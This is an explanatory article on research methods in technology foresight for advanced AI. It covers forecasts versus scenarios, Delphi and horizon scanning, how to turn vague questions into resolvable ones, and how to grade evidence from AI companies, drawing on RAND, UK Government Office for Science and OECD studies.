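# Research methods in technology foresight studies of advanced AI

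## What a foresight study of advanced AI is

Technology foresight is the structured study of several possible futures of a technology, meant to inform present decisions. It began in military research after the Second World War and spread to large companies and then to governments. A foresight study of advanced AI applies its methods to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Researchers want to know how far these systems may develop by a target year, who will control them, and which choices a government or company can sensibly make before the outcome is known.

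Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Definitions vary a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, some based on tasks and others on economic growth or on AI that automates AI research. Anyone who quotes a date for AGI therefore has to state which definition the date is based on.

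Such a study draws on measurements (spending on data centres, training computation, test scores), documents and expert judgement. One common measurement is an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By METR's figures, the horizon for software tasks at about 50 per cent success rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office adds that these figures cover one kind of task at partial reliability and do not prove that models can work as autonomously on other tasks.

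The output of a foresight study depends on the client. *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare, 2023) describes a Korean government study with a target year of 2045. Its team listed 241 future technologies and asked experts how important each was, when it would arrive and what policy it needed; 2,147 experts answered the first round and 1,617 the second. This kind of output serves people who plan research budgets. Other clients want a few written scenarios, dated probabilities, or a list of warning signs.

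Governments are the main customers for foresight studies. Singapore, Canada, Finland and nearly all EU institutions use foresight. In AI, think tanks and research organisations also produce a good share of the studies, on questions they choose themselves.

### Forecast, scenario and foresight

People often use these words interchangeably, which causes many disputes about AI studies. One possible development will serve as an example here: AI systems that can do most of the tasks of a person who works remotely at a computer.

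A forecast states what will happen by a given date, or how probable it is. An illustrative example is "There is a 40 per cent chance that such a system exists by the end of 2030." A forecast is of little use without resolution criteria, the written rule by which someone will later judge it true or false. The criteria should specify which tasks count, how many the system must perform, and what error rate is allowed. Once many of a forecaster's predictions have resolved, one can also check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of the events. Events given a 40 per cent chance should happen about 40 per cent of the time. Forecasts also depend on how the criteria are worded. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median date for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that the site's criteria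 are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI, so that date can't be applied directly to the remote worker.

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, without an estimate of how likely that future is. Two scenarios from the Government Office for Science assume nearly the same capability, AI that can automate most of a remote worker's tasks, but describe different effects on employment. In "Augmented Growth", AI can do this by 2030, but legal and social obstacles and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most of the work, and many new jobs appear. In "Transformation Economy", the capability arrives from 2029, firms adopt it fast, large proportions of cognitive workers lose their jobs by 2030, and the profits go mostly abroad. Even a well-calibrated forecast of the capability alone would not be enough for a labour ministry to decide which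 scenario to prepare for.

Foresight is the larger activity of putting forecasts and scenarios to use. Suppose the ministry has to decide on a long retraining programme for clerical staff. Its officials would test the plan against both scenarios, and against a slower one in which the capability never arrives, to find where it fails. There are new roles to train people for under "Augmented Growth", but there may be few under "Transformation Economy", where the money might do more good as income support. The officials could then choose a version that works tolerably in every scenario, or one that they can change later, and agree now on the signs that would make them change it.

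Practitioners disagree about how far probabilities belong in foresight studies. The Government Office for Science assigns none to its scenarios. It argues that scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the range of outcomes, and where more data will not settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also advise planners to use forecasts mainly to structure scenarios, but they hold that some of the inputs, such as trends in computing power, have real predictive value.

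The second position seems better, because scenario writers cannot avoid forecasting altogether. Even the lowest score on the British office's capability scale means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and none of its five futures contains a standstill. The office states this forecast openly, as a key finding that capabilities will continue to increase. Sarma and colleagues similarly assume that investment and progress will continue at some rate, but they concede that the conditions for another "AI winter", a long lull in research progress, remain plausible. Leaving a future out of a set of scenarios implies a judgement about its likelihood or relevance, even where no number appears, so readers have reason to check which futures are missing.

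### Where the methods come from

Both of the classic methods go back to RAND, the American research organisation. One is Delphi, a way of questioning experts in several rounds, which RAND staff developed with the US Air Force. A later critical analysis of the technique by RAND dates its origin to the late 1940s, Dannemand Andersen and colleagues to the 1950s, and the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* to the late 1950s, when Olaf Helmer, who went on to co-found that institute, was working on it. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) was an early application to technology. By the time of RAND's critical analysis there were hundreds of Delphi studies, in the Soviet Union and Japan as well as the West.

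The other method is scenario planning, which the oil company Shell adopted and developed for business. The Japanese think tank CIGS (2024) counts Shell's anticipation of a possible oil crisis as the first success of scenario work, after which other companies copied the technique. Shell's planners had a credible account of how a shortage could happen, rather than a prediction of its date.

Japan has run a large Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years since 1971. In the first six, up to 1997, experts answered two rounds of questions on when a technology would be realised and how significant it was, and the organisers used the second round to draw the answers towards a consensus (Japan SPOTLIGHT, 2015). According to The Tokyo Foundation, the first seven surveys centred on technology itself, and from the eighth onwards the organisers also meant them to inform the government's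 basic plan for science and innovation. NISTEP, the state institute responsible, named the sixth basic plan as one of the policies that the eleventh survey was to inform. Germany, France and Britain started their own national programmes in the early 1990s.

AI forecasting developed largely outside this tradition. Its early practitioners argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the brain's capacity. Surveys of AI researchers came later, followed by specialised groups. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model used comparisons with biological brains and evolution to estimate the computation needed to train a human-level system. It appeared as a draft on an internet forum. METR, Metaculus and Epoch AI, which compiles data on AI trends, publish mostly on their own websites. Sarma and colleagues found that the literature they wanted to review was predominantly on blogs, forums and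 prediction platforms, with comparatively little in academic journals. The separation was never complete, since they also cite a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI conducted between 2014 and 2024.

Publishing this way is fast, which is an advantage in a field where a year-old figure may be useless. But it also means some of the most influential models have had no formal peer review, so anyone who relies on one has to do some of the checking a referee would have done.

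### The order of work

Most studies go through roughly the same steps, whatever names their authors give them.

1. Question. The team and its client settle which decision the study should help with, the target year, and what terms such as AGI will mean.
2. Evidence. The team collects measured trends and does horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change that may matter later.
3. Judgement. Where data run out, the team turns to expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from experts. Delphi is one form of it: anonymous experts see the group's answers and reasons between rounds and may revise their own.
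4. Scenarios. The team picks out the critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is highly uncertain, and combines them into a few distinct futures. Morphological analysis is a common aid here. It consists of listing every combination of the states of several factors and removing those that cannot hold together.
5. Uncertainty. The authors set down how sure they are of each part and where they cannot give a probability at all.
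6. Use. Officials or managers try out their plans against the results.
7. Later checking. Someone goes back, after a year or five, to compare the study with events.

In practice, projects often return to earlier steps. An expert's objection at the third step can reopen the question, as can news at any point. The amount of labour varies greatly, though the core team can be small even when the panel is large. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues put the project team for a Delphi study at two to six people, working under a steering committee that represents the sponsor.

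Checking forecasts against outcomes is the step that foresight teams most easily drop. *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight* (Yuan, 2025) sets out a process for a Chinese state foresight institute that starts with visions and trends, moves through lists of technologies to the selection of critical ones, and ends when the results reach planners and investors. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues include a follow-up phase, but it is for spreading the findings and recording lessons about the topic and the process. Checks are even scarcer for AGI forecasts, because hardly any of the important ones have reached their target dates.

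### How often governments use each method

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) coded national AI strategies for eight foresight methods and counted how many strategies contained each.

| Method | Share of strategies |
|---|---|
| Expert panels | 80% |
| Horizon scanning | 65% |
| Scenario development | 55% |
| Technology roadmapping | 45% |
| Trend extrapolation | 40% |
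| Participatory workshops | 35% |
| Delphi | 25% |
| Cross-impact analysis | 20% |

(Roadmapping lays out planned steps towards a technology over time; cross-impact analysis is an estimate of how one event would change the chances of others.)

These figures need careful interpretation. Azin and Zandhessami give their sample as "15-20" strategies, but they list 20 countries, and every percentage is a multiple of five, as it would be with 20. So 80 per cent means 16 strategies and 25 per cent means five. Half of the countries are European. They chose the sample for variety, not at random, and by their count more than 60 countries had published a strategy. They describe the period as 2017 to 2025, but no strategy in their list is later than September 2021, so the whole sample predates ChatGPT.

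The coding is a bigger worry. Azin and Zandhessami counted a method as present when a document applied it without naming it, so nearly any government that consulted specialists might qualify as having used an expert panel. Two coders working independently reached a kappa of 0.78, where kappa measures agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but two people can agree on a generous rule, and the figure covers objectives and policy instruments as well as foresight methods.

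The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence. The ranking is more believable, because several coding errors would not erase a gap between 16 strategies and five. Governments writing their first AI strategies seem to have asked experts for advice far more often than they put them through a structured procedure like Delphi.

### Three studies to follow

Three recent projects, which differ in sponsor and in aim, show how the steps work out in practice.

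The Government Office for Science serves the whole British government and works under its chief scientific adviser. It developed its first set of AI scenarios for 2030 in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, and published them in April 2025. The field had changed a lot by then, and on 15 June 2026 the office published an update, prepared with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The update has six critical uncertainties and five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", each with a short outlook to 2040. Departments are meant to use the scenarios as a common baseline for testing policy, so the scenarios exclude anything the UK government might do.

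*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a study for policymakers by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), took from August 2024 to April 2025. The team narrowed 25 factors to nine and wrote five storylines (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), which they told year by year and gave alternative endings. They modelled the study on Shell's energy scenarios, RAND's work on emerging technology and "What 2026 looks like", a single imagined timeline that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, so it combines the older tradition with the newer one. Twenty experts from outside industry commented on drafts. The main feedback sessions took place in November 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that changed many people's view of the American lead, and CFG had to account for the release without another structured round of feedback. The team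 considered giving likelihoods but decided against it.

The RAND study, by contrast, reviews how other people forecast AGI. Sarma and three colleagues drafted it between October and December 2025, largely with language models, and RAND published it in 2026. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology initiated the project and funded it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The team endorses no date for AGI. They assess how reliable surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models are, and explain why experts disagree. Of their eight recommendations, three cover how decision-makers, chiefly American ones, should use forecasts, and five cover how to improve the forecasts.

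## Setting the question and choosing the methods

A foresight study should start from a decision that someone has to make. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, asks teams to set up the study in a "Phase 0", before they map variables, scan for trends or write scenarios. Studies of advanced AI badly need this stage, because the obvious question is when AGI will arrive, and often the client can't use any of the many answers to it.

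### From a decision to a question

The team has to find out who will act on the answer, what options they have, when they must choose, and which finding would move them from one option to another. Clients usually find the last question the hardest. Before any research starts, it helps to ask them what they would do if the forecast were 2030, 2040 or never. If they would do the same thing in every case, they don't need a forecast of the date.

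Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies that are worth having whenever advanced AI arrives, such as keeping a staff of experts who can evaluate AI systems, from those that make sense only under a particular assumption about timing. For example, strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI is expected early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is expected late. A study of when advanced AI will arrive can only change decisions about the second kind of policy.

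Even then, a probability alone may not help much. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a forecast does not show how a decision would change the outcome. An official who reads that an event has a 20 per cent chance does not learn whether a new programme would reduce it to 10. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions instead, such as how the expected path of AI changes under different investment policies. To write such a question, the team has to separate what the client controls from what it does not, as the Government Office for Science did when it left UK government action out of its scenarios.

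Clients often have to decide sooner than they expect. Suppose large job losses could plausibly begin in 2032, and a labour ministry needs four years to legislate for and build a new income support system. The ministry has to decide by 2028, so its study should concentrate on what anyone will be able to know by then.

### Capability, deployment and effects on society

People use the term AGI for events that may be many years apart. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. In the first, an AI system with a given capability exists, probably only inside the company that developed it. In the second, deployment, widely used products and workflows include the capability. The third begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

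A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 usually means the first stage, while an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 means the last. Both can be right if the effects take 15 years to follow. The electrification of American factories is a precedent, since productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on this precedent. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI system might speed up its own deployment. But the number of users is weak evidence of how far firms have reorganised their work.

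The two predictions are therefore compatible, but the two people may still disagree. A team can find out by asking each of them for both dates. If the computer scientist expects heavy job losses by 2032, they disagree about the lag between capability and effect, and the study should look into that.

Which stage to ask about depends on the client. A security agency needs to know about the first stage, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. A labour ministry can mostly respond to observed effects on jobs, provided it has already built the means to do so. Exercises that RAND ran in 2024 showed how much this matters, as participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

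The first stage is also the hardest for the security agency to observe. A company may keep its system private, and laboratory tests may miss the broad capabilities that worry people most. Some frameworks instead set thresholds for inputs, such as the amount of training computation, which officials may find easier to measure. Sarma and colleagues accept input thresholds only as a supplement, because the same input can produce different capabilities and developers can arrange their work to stay under a threshold.

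### Rewriting a vague question

Clients often ask questions like "When will AI replace researchers?" This wording is too vague for anyone to show that an answer is wrong. "Replace" could refer to any of the three stages, and "researchers" covers everyone from doctoral students to heads of laboratories.

Take an invented client, a national research council. By June 2027 it must decide how many doctoral places in computer science to fund from autumn 2028. Those students will look for jobs in about 2032. If the council expected far fewer research jobs by then, it would move some of the money to shorter courses. The decision thus settles the stage (effects on employment) and the target year (2032). The council also has to supply the threshold, by saying how large a fall would change its mind. Assume it answers 20 per cent, and that the national statistics office counts researchers every year.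 The question then becomes:

> Will the statistics office's count of computer science researchers, in full-time equivalents, be at least 20 per cent lower for 2032 than for 2026? The question uses the first figure the office publishes for each year. It is void if spending on computer science research, adjusted for inflation, is lower in 2032 than in 2026, or if no figure for 2032 appears by the end of 2034. If the office changes its definition of a researcher, a panel the council appoints in advance will choose the closest comparable figure.

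Most of this text is resolution criteria, and each clause prevents a later argument. Statisticians revise their figures, so the criteria have to specify which version counts. The spending clause makes the question conditional, since the council would learn little about AI from a fall in jobs after a budget cut. A steep rise in salaries could still reduce the number of researchers, even if AI played no part. The team should note this next to the question rather than add another exception, because no list of exceptions will be complete.

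A security agency might bring the same vague question because it worries that AI could speed up its own development. The agency needs a question with a capability threshold, such as "By 31 December 2029, will an AI system complete at least 80 of 100 unpublished AI research projects without human help, each about two weeks' work for an experienced researcher?" An independent evaluator would keep the projects secret and have referees mark the results without knowing whether a person or a machine produced them. The question has to specify the length of the projects. Wijk and colleagues found in 2024 that AI agents could outperform human experts on short research engineering tasks, but that the humans gained more from extra time.

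Published thresholds often need the same treatment. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest revising assumptions about long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research. Judging whether this has happened would first require deciding whether the percentage refers to hours, tasks or spending. AI companies also hold the best data, and much of the public evidence consists of their researchers' own reports. Self-reports can be badly wrong. In a METR trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced software developers believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower.

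### What the narrow version leaves out

The 100 projects cover only part of a researcher's job, so an AI system could pass the test even if every laboratory still needed its staff. The projects leave out choosing a problem, keeping a programme going for years, training younger colleagues and working at a laboratory bench.

A narrower target also tends to give an earlier date. Sarma and colleagues expect Metaculus and the prediction markets to give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions, because these sites have to define AGI by something verifiable.

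The logic is simple. Suppose that replacing a researcher takes three abilities, which AI systems acquire at dates *A*, *B* and *C*. Replacement becomes possible at the latest of the three:

*T* = max(*A*, *B*, *C*) ≥ *A*

The first ability alone can therefore never have a later arrival date than all three together. If each ability has a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2030, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them exist by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If they tend to arrive together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed 50 per cent. The choice of target can shift forecast dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for human-level machine intelligence and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

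This holds only when the criteria drop requirements, and sometimes they add one. Some forecasting questions on AGI include a robotics test, which someone interested only in desk work would not ask for, and this can make the forecast date later. It is therefore worth checking whether each clause makes the date earlier or later.

A team that narrows a broad idea to a specific target can recover some of what it lost by asking a second question about how the two are linked. It could ask how likely research jobs are to fall by 20 per cent within five years if an AI system passes the test of 100 projects. Experts who agree about the test may disagree sharply about this, and the council in the example would learn more from that disagreement than from one about the test.

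### Matching the method to the uncertainty

Most studies follow the same steps, but practitioners keep developing different ways to carry out each one, according to *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight* (Hines, 2026). A team therefore has many methods to choose from. A sensible way to choose is to ask why the answer to each part of the question is uncertain. The table applies this to the research council's question.

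| Situation | Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable series of data exists | Extrapolation | Past growth in research jobs and spending | Misses breaks in the trend |
| Some people know, but have not published | Expert elicitation | How much routine research AI companies already leave to models | Experts may exaggerate, or know less than they think |
| Several factors affect one another | Scenarios | AI capability, the price of computing and university budgets | Readers may take a vivid story for a likely one |
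| The team does not know which factors matter | Horizon scanning | New kinds of research job, or firms that sell automated experiments | Produces long lists without priorities |

A series is stable enough to extrapolate if it has grown at a similar rate in different periods, if the measure still has room to rise, and if whatever drives the growth is likely to continue. Training computation for the leading AI models is a fair candidate because it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Scores on a single test are usually unsuitable, because models often come close to the maximum within two years of the test's release.

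Most studies need more than one method, since different parts of a question are uncertain for different reasons. Scanning normally comes first, because the team needs a list that includes the important uncertainties before it can choose the critical ones.

Researchers should write down why they chose their methods. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, needed methods for teams that discuss the possible harms and benefits of an AI product. They collected 30 methods and applied four criteria. A method had to address future implications, suit broad contexts, apply to products as well as processes, and focus on either generating ideas or narrowing them down. Six methods, including Delphi, met all four. The researchers chose the Futures Wheel and empathy mapping, partly because companies already used them. In the Futures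 Wheel, participants map chains of consequences in rings around a trend. In empathy mapping, they describe what a particular person affected by the product sees, thinks and feels.

Readers can retrace these steps and object to any of them. For instance, popularity with companies is poor evidence that a method works, although it was a reasonable criterion here because the researchers wanted to test tools already in use. None of their criteria concerns uncertainty, so their procedure is better suited to choosing between similar methods once a team knows which row of the table applies to it.

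### The rule applied to four cases

*Anticipatory Methods for the Emergence of Radically New Technologies* (van Veen and Ortt, TU Delft, 2026) also treats uncertainty as the basis for choosing a method. The editorial draws on four case studies: quantum technologies in healthcare, fusion energy, defence technologies, and the emergence of technology clusters. It compares horizon scanning, scenario planning, Delphi, and the computer analysis of weak signals (faint early signs of change). The abstract lists the cases and methods in matching order, which suggests one method for each case.

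On that reading, using horizon scanning for quantum healthcare fits the rule, because the field is new and scattered and the first task is to find out what exists. In *The Identification of Emerging Quantum Technologies in the Healthcare Sector* (2026), the NIHR Innovation Observatory, a British health research body, scanned the same field through clinical trials, published literature and informal intelligence. It found 116 technologies, most of them aids to diagnosis. A health service could use that list to decide what to investigate next, but not when to buy.

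Foresight work on fusion used scenarios, which also suit the subject, because a breakthrough in the physics matters little if costs stay high or the public objects. Alrammah's fusion study for Saudi Arabia covers these uncertainties, but combines scenarios with scanning, expert elicitation and trend analysis. Its three scenarios are optimistic, moderate and conservative, and in the optimistic one fusion supplies 10 to 15 per cent of the country's electricity by 2045. Labels like these put every future on a single scale from good to bad, which makes it hard to show, for example, cheap fusion meeting public resistance.

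In defence, where much knowledge is secret, researchers chose Delphi. The method suits this field less well, because the experts who know most may not be free to answer, and no expert can know what will happen in the 2040s. The European Defence Agency relied on experts for its own study of defence technologies in 2040 and beyond, but it also had them review past predictions, and a core group of "futures tellers" imagined a set of possible futures.

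Weak-signal analysis was used to study technology clusters. It is a form of scanning for cases where nobody can say in advance which technologies will matter. Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini (2025) did similar work for the European Commission, using text mining on scientific papers and patents. They detected 221 weak signals in twelve clusters in 2024.

The rule fits these choices reasonably well, but none of the four cases tests extrapolation as a main method. Van Veen and Ortt conclude that forecasting is suitable only where the uncertainty is mainly epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would reduce it. Methods that explore several plausible futures can be used under any kind of uncertainty. A team can therefore nearly always justify scenarios, but it has to show that a forecast is possible before making one.

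They also argue that the distance to the target year matters only under certain kinds of uncertainty. This seems right, because a statistician can estimate the number of 40-year-olds in 2045 more reliably than anyone can predict which AI company will lead two years from now.

The four cases are still weak evidence that the rule gives better results. If each technology had its own method, nobody can tell whether Delphi would have done worse than scenarios on fusion. In its call for papers, the journal Futures & Foresight Science had asked for evidence on how effective the methods are under different conditions, which would require using several methods on the same question. The journal also suggested generative AI as a subject, but none of the four cases is about it.

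### Signs of a badly set question

Respondents may disagree only because they define a term differently. To check, the team can give them all the same written definition and ask again. If the answers now agree, the first round recorded little more than how each person used the term. With AGI, the disagreement will probably shrink but not disappear, because Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

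A worse mistake is to run a study that no decision depends on. The team can guard against this by drafting the recommendation for each possible result before the work begins. If the drafts are the same, or if the results will arrive after the client has to choose, the team needs to change the question.

Clients may also promise more than they will do. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached near-maximum scores on tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against using indicators to trigger a response automatically, since people will dispute what a threshold means when a system crosses it. More realistically, the client can state in writing which finding would make it reopen the decision.

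## Scanning documents and early signals for evidence

Horizon scanning normally comes first in a foresight study. In *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, Cuhls (2019) limits it to looking for new developments and providing information about them, and assigns debate and strategy to other phases of foresight.

Simbarashe Nhokovedzo's comparison of scanning with Delphi in the Journal of Futures Studies divides a scan into six steps. The team identifies the need, chooses sources or participants, collects information, analyses it, communicates the results and helps decision-makers use them. It should then repeat the scan from time to time to see which signals have grown or faded. Collection and analysis make up most of the work, so it helps to divide those two steps further.

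### From scope to stopping rule

A hypothetical digital ministry keeps sensitive data about roads, power lines and water supply closed to the public. By the end of 2027 it must decide whether closing the data is still enough, since AI may let outsiders work out the same information from other sources. The scope of its scan could be "early signs, in any country, that someone has used AI to reconstruct information that a public body keeps closed". The scope also needs to exclude some cases, such as ordinary theft by hackers. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues reserve scanning for topics whose potential most experts and decision-makers do not yet recognise. Well-known trends still count as evidence, but they can be found without a scan.

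Before searching, the team should choose its types of source and set a minimum number of documents for each. The ministry might use preprints, patents, company documents, court files, the trade press and interviews with engineers who run the systems. Some sources should be in languages other than English. The McGuinness Institute (2026), a New Zealand think tank, published feedback from the foresight expert Aaron Maniam, who stressed that scanning depends on diverse voices, methods and sources. UN Global Pulse's *A Horizon Scan User Manual* (2023) puts the core team at 10 to 20 people, with more joining workshops to validate the results. A smaller team can cover fewer types of source, provided it lists the ones it left out.

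The team should test its search terms, for example by collecting ten documents it already knows to be relevant and checking how many the search finds. If the search misses four, the terms are too narrow, probably because engineers and academics use different words for the same thing. The team should save the exact wording, the database, the date and the number of results so that someone else can repeat the search.

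The scanner then enters each signal into a record with fixed fields while reading. The fixed fields make it obvious when the scanner has no date or no original source for a claim. Eionet's *Horizon Scanning Guide*, written for European environmental policy, includes templates for each step.

Next, the team merges duplicates. Two records are duplicates if they describe the same event, or if one describes a special case of the other. The merged record should keep all the sources, but two articles based on the same press release count as one source.

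At least two people then rate each signal from 1 to 5 for impact and for uncertainty, without seeing each other's scores. Impact is how much the signal would change the client's decision if it grew. Uncertainty is how hard it is to predict the signal's future course, regardless of the quality of the source, so a well-documented event can still have a high uncertainty score. Signals that score high on both are candidates for critical uncertainties, while those with high impact and low uncertainty belong in every scenario.

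Outside experts review the ratings for errors and gaps. In *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, for example, Zable and Verhulst (2026) describe two workshops they held at the Governance Lab of New York University with 19 senior practitioners from governments, international bodies, companies and research institutes. The participants named emerging developments, asked whether each one was a passing event or a lasting change, and tested them against their own experience, including counter-examples.

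Finally, the team needs a rule for when to stop, or it will keep searching until the money runs out. It could stop searching a type of source once 50 documents in a row produce no new record. That shows only that this type of source has little more to offer. If one interview with an engineer then yields three new signals, the team should do more interviews.

### A filled-in record

One case from the New York workshops falls within the ministry's scope. The ratings below are illustrative, and the grade comes from a scale explained later in this section.

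| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | A navigation app in Taiwan displayed accurate countdowns for red lights, although the authorities had never released the traffic-light data |
| How it worked | The company combined GPS traces with the patterns of where vehicles stopped |
| Source | Zable and Verhulst, June 2026, from expert workshops held in 2025 and 2026 |
| Date of the event | To be established |
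| Grade of source | D (an account without measurements) |
| Possible consequence | Closing a dataset no longer protects the information in it |
| Reason for doubt | Traffic lights follow regular cycles, so simple statistics might be enough, and the method may fail on less regular systems |
| Impact | 4 out of 5 |
| Uncertainty | 4 out of 5 |
| Assumption it challenges | Governments can control knowledge of infrastructure by restricting access |
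| Next check | By January 2027, compare the app with real lights and look for a second case outside traffic |
| Status | Keep as a lead |

Scanners most often want to skip the "reason for doubt" field, since they have just found something interesting. It matters a great deal here because, if simple statistics can predict the lights, the case provides little evidence about what more advanced AI will make possible, though the ministry would still have a problem with its closed data.

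### The OECD study of 129 exercises

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (April 2026), a guide for policymakers, draws on 129 international exercises from 2020 to 2025. Some of the material came from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, which gathered 64 technology scans from the same years for its *Scan of scans* project and contributed to a taxonomy of the organisations that carry them out. The institute included only publicly available scans, so the collection omits any that companies and defence ministries keep private. A collection like this can show how varied practice is, but not how many governments scan or how well scanning works.

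Scanning exercises range from the work of single government units to international initiatives, and some scanners now use AI to analyse their material. The OECD says that scanners struggle to interpret early signals, and that they need robust standards and more international collaboration for their results to inform policy effectively.

Four recent scans illustrate the lack of standards. Eulaerts and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, listed 221 signals, and the NIHR Innovation Observatory listed 116. The second volume of *Eyes on the Future*, by another team at the centre, listed 30 signals, chosen for their potential impact from a review of other organisations' reports. Zable and Verhulst ended with seven. The first list consists of patterns in publications, while the last consists of broad changes that experts agree on, such as "the open-data paradigm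 is under strain". Readers therefore cannot add the lists together or conclude that the longest is the most thorough.

Early signals are hard to interpret because they are ambiguous by definition. The Taiwanese app could be the start of a general loss of secrecy or just a clever trick with traffic lights, and a better search would not settle which. A second, different case would help, so scheduling the next check matters as much as the first rating.

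A standard scanning method is unlikely to work for everyone. Fraunhofer ISI's *Models of Horizon Scanning*, an earlier study for the European Commission, concluded that no single model suits all purposes. A reporting standard is more realistic. Whatever their method, teams could report their search terms, cut-off date, definition of a signal and the items they rejected.

### Searching papers and patents by computer

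Software can process far more documents than a team of people can. In a survey covered by the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025), between 60 and 69 per cent of the participating foresight experts used AI for early research such as scanning and grouping signals.

Computational scanning mostly relies on topic clustering, growth rates and citation bursts. Topic clustering groups documents that use similar words or cite similar works. A group that did not exist a few years ago may be a new field. Growth rates show which groups are expanding faster than research as a whole. A citation burst is a sudden rise in how often other authors cite a paper. It often marks a result that many researchers have begun to use, but it may also mark one that many are trying to refute.

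Eulaerts and colleagues, in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (2025), measure a topic's "activeness", the share of all documents on it that date from the last three years:

activeness = documents from 2021–2023 ÷ documents from 1996–2023

A topic with the same output every year would have an activeness score of 3/28, or about 11 per cent. If its output doubled every year, it would score 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8, or about 88 per cent. Real scores are a little lower because the data stop in June 2023. A second measure, "persistence", is the number of years over which relevant documents have appeared. The two are best read together. For example, reconfigurable intelligent surfaces, materials that steer radio waves, had a persistence of more than two decades but an activeness of 95 per cent, which suggests that work on an old idea has recently grown quickly.

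The software counts words, however, and researchers often give old work a new name. Suppose they published 900 papers on a technique up to 2020, then renamed it and published another 300 by the end of 2023. A search for the new name finds only the 300 recent papers, so activeness is 100 per cent, while a search for both names finds all 1,200 and gives 25 per cent. The opposite error occurs when a new technology keeps an old name. Researchers used the term "language model" for decades before systems like ChatGPT, so the older papers would make today's models look less new than they are.

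The European list contains several examples, including "Industry 5.0", which Eulaerts and colleagues themselves describe as not a technology as such. For each topic, they divided each country's share of the papers by its share of all papers. For Industry 5.0, the result was 3.19 for India, 1.77 for the EU and 0.24 for Japan. Japanese factories are well automated, so Japan's figure is probably low because Japanese researchers use other terms for similar ideas, such as their government's slogan, "Society 5.0".

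Six of the 25 signals under AI and machine learning are variants of federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on separate devices. "Trustworthy AI" and "trustworthy machine learning" appear as two signals. Sustainable aviation fuel appears under both aerospace and energy. Specialists may have reasons to keep some of these separate, but a reader who counts signals to judge how active a field is will count some work twice.

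To guard against such errors, someone has to read a few papers from each group, including the oldest, and ask what researchers can do now that they couldn't do before. If only the term is new, the team should merge the record with the older topic.

The other weakness is delay. Eulaerts and colleagues detected their signals during 2024, in data that ended in mid-2023, and published them in 2025. Patent information is older still, because an application normally becomes public about 18 months after filing. This delay does little harm in advanced materials, where the technologies on the list had been in development for about ten years on average, but in AI it can make the result useless as a warning. For example, the list includes large language models as a weak signal, although ChatGPT had been public for more than a year when the team detected its signals.

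### Grading AI sources

Much of the influential work on AI appears on blogs, forums and organisations' own websites, so a search of journals and patents would miss it. A team therefore can't use journal publication as its test of quality. Peer review can also take so long that a newly published paper describes models that nobody uses any more.

Foresight studies need evidence from AI companies, which know their systems best. But these companies choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and they have products to sell. A company's admission that its model failed a safety test is therefore usually more credible than a claim that it passed. One exception is a warning about a model's dangerous abilities, which also advertises how capable the model is. Honest reports can also be wrong, as METR's trial with software developers showed.

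The scale below grades each claim separately, because one organisation can publish both careful measurements and loose predictions.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| A | Independent measurement; outsiders can check the method and data | Can support a major finding alone |
| B | Independent measurement with a published method but closed data | Needs a second source for a major finding |
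| C | A developer's measurement of its own system, with the method described | Name the developer; needs an independent source for a major finding |
| D | An account or opinion from a named source, without measurements | A lead to follow up |
| E | An anonymous or untraceable claim | Log it only |

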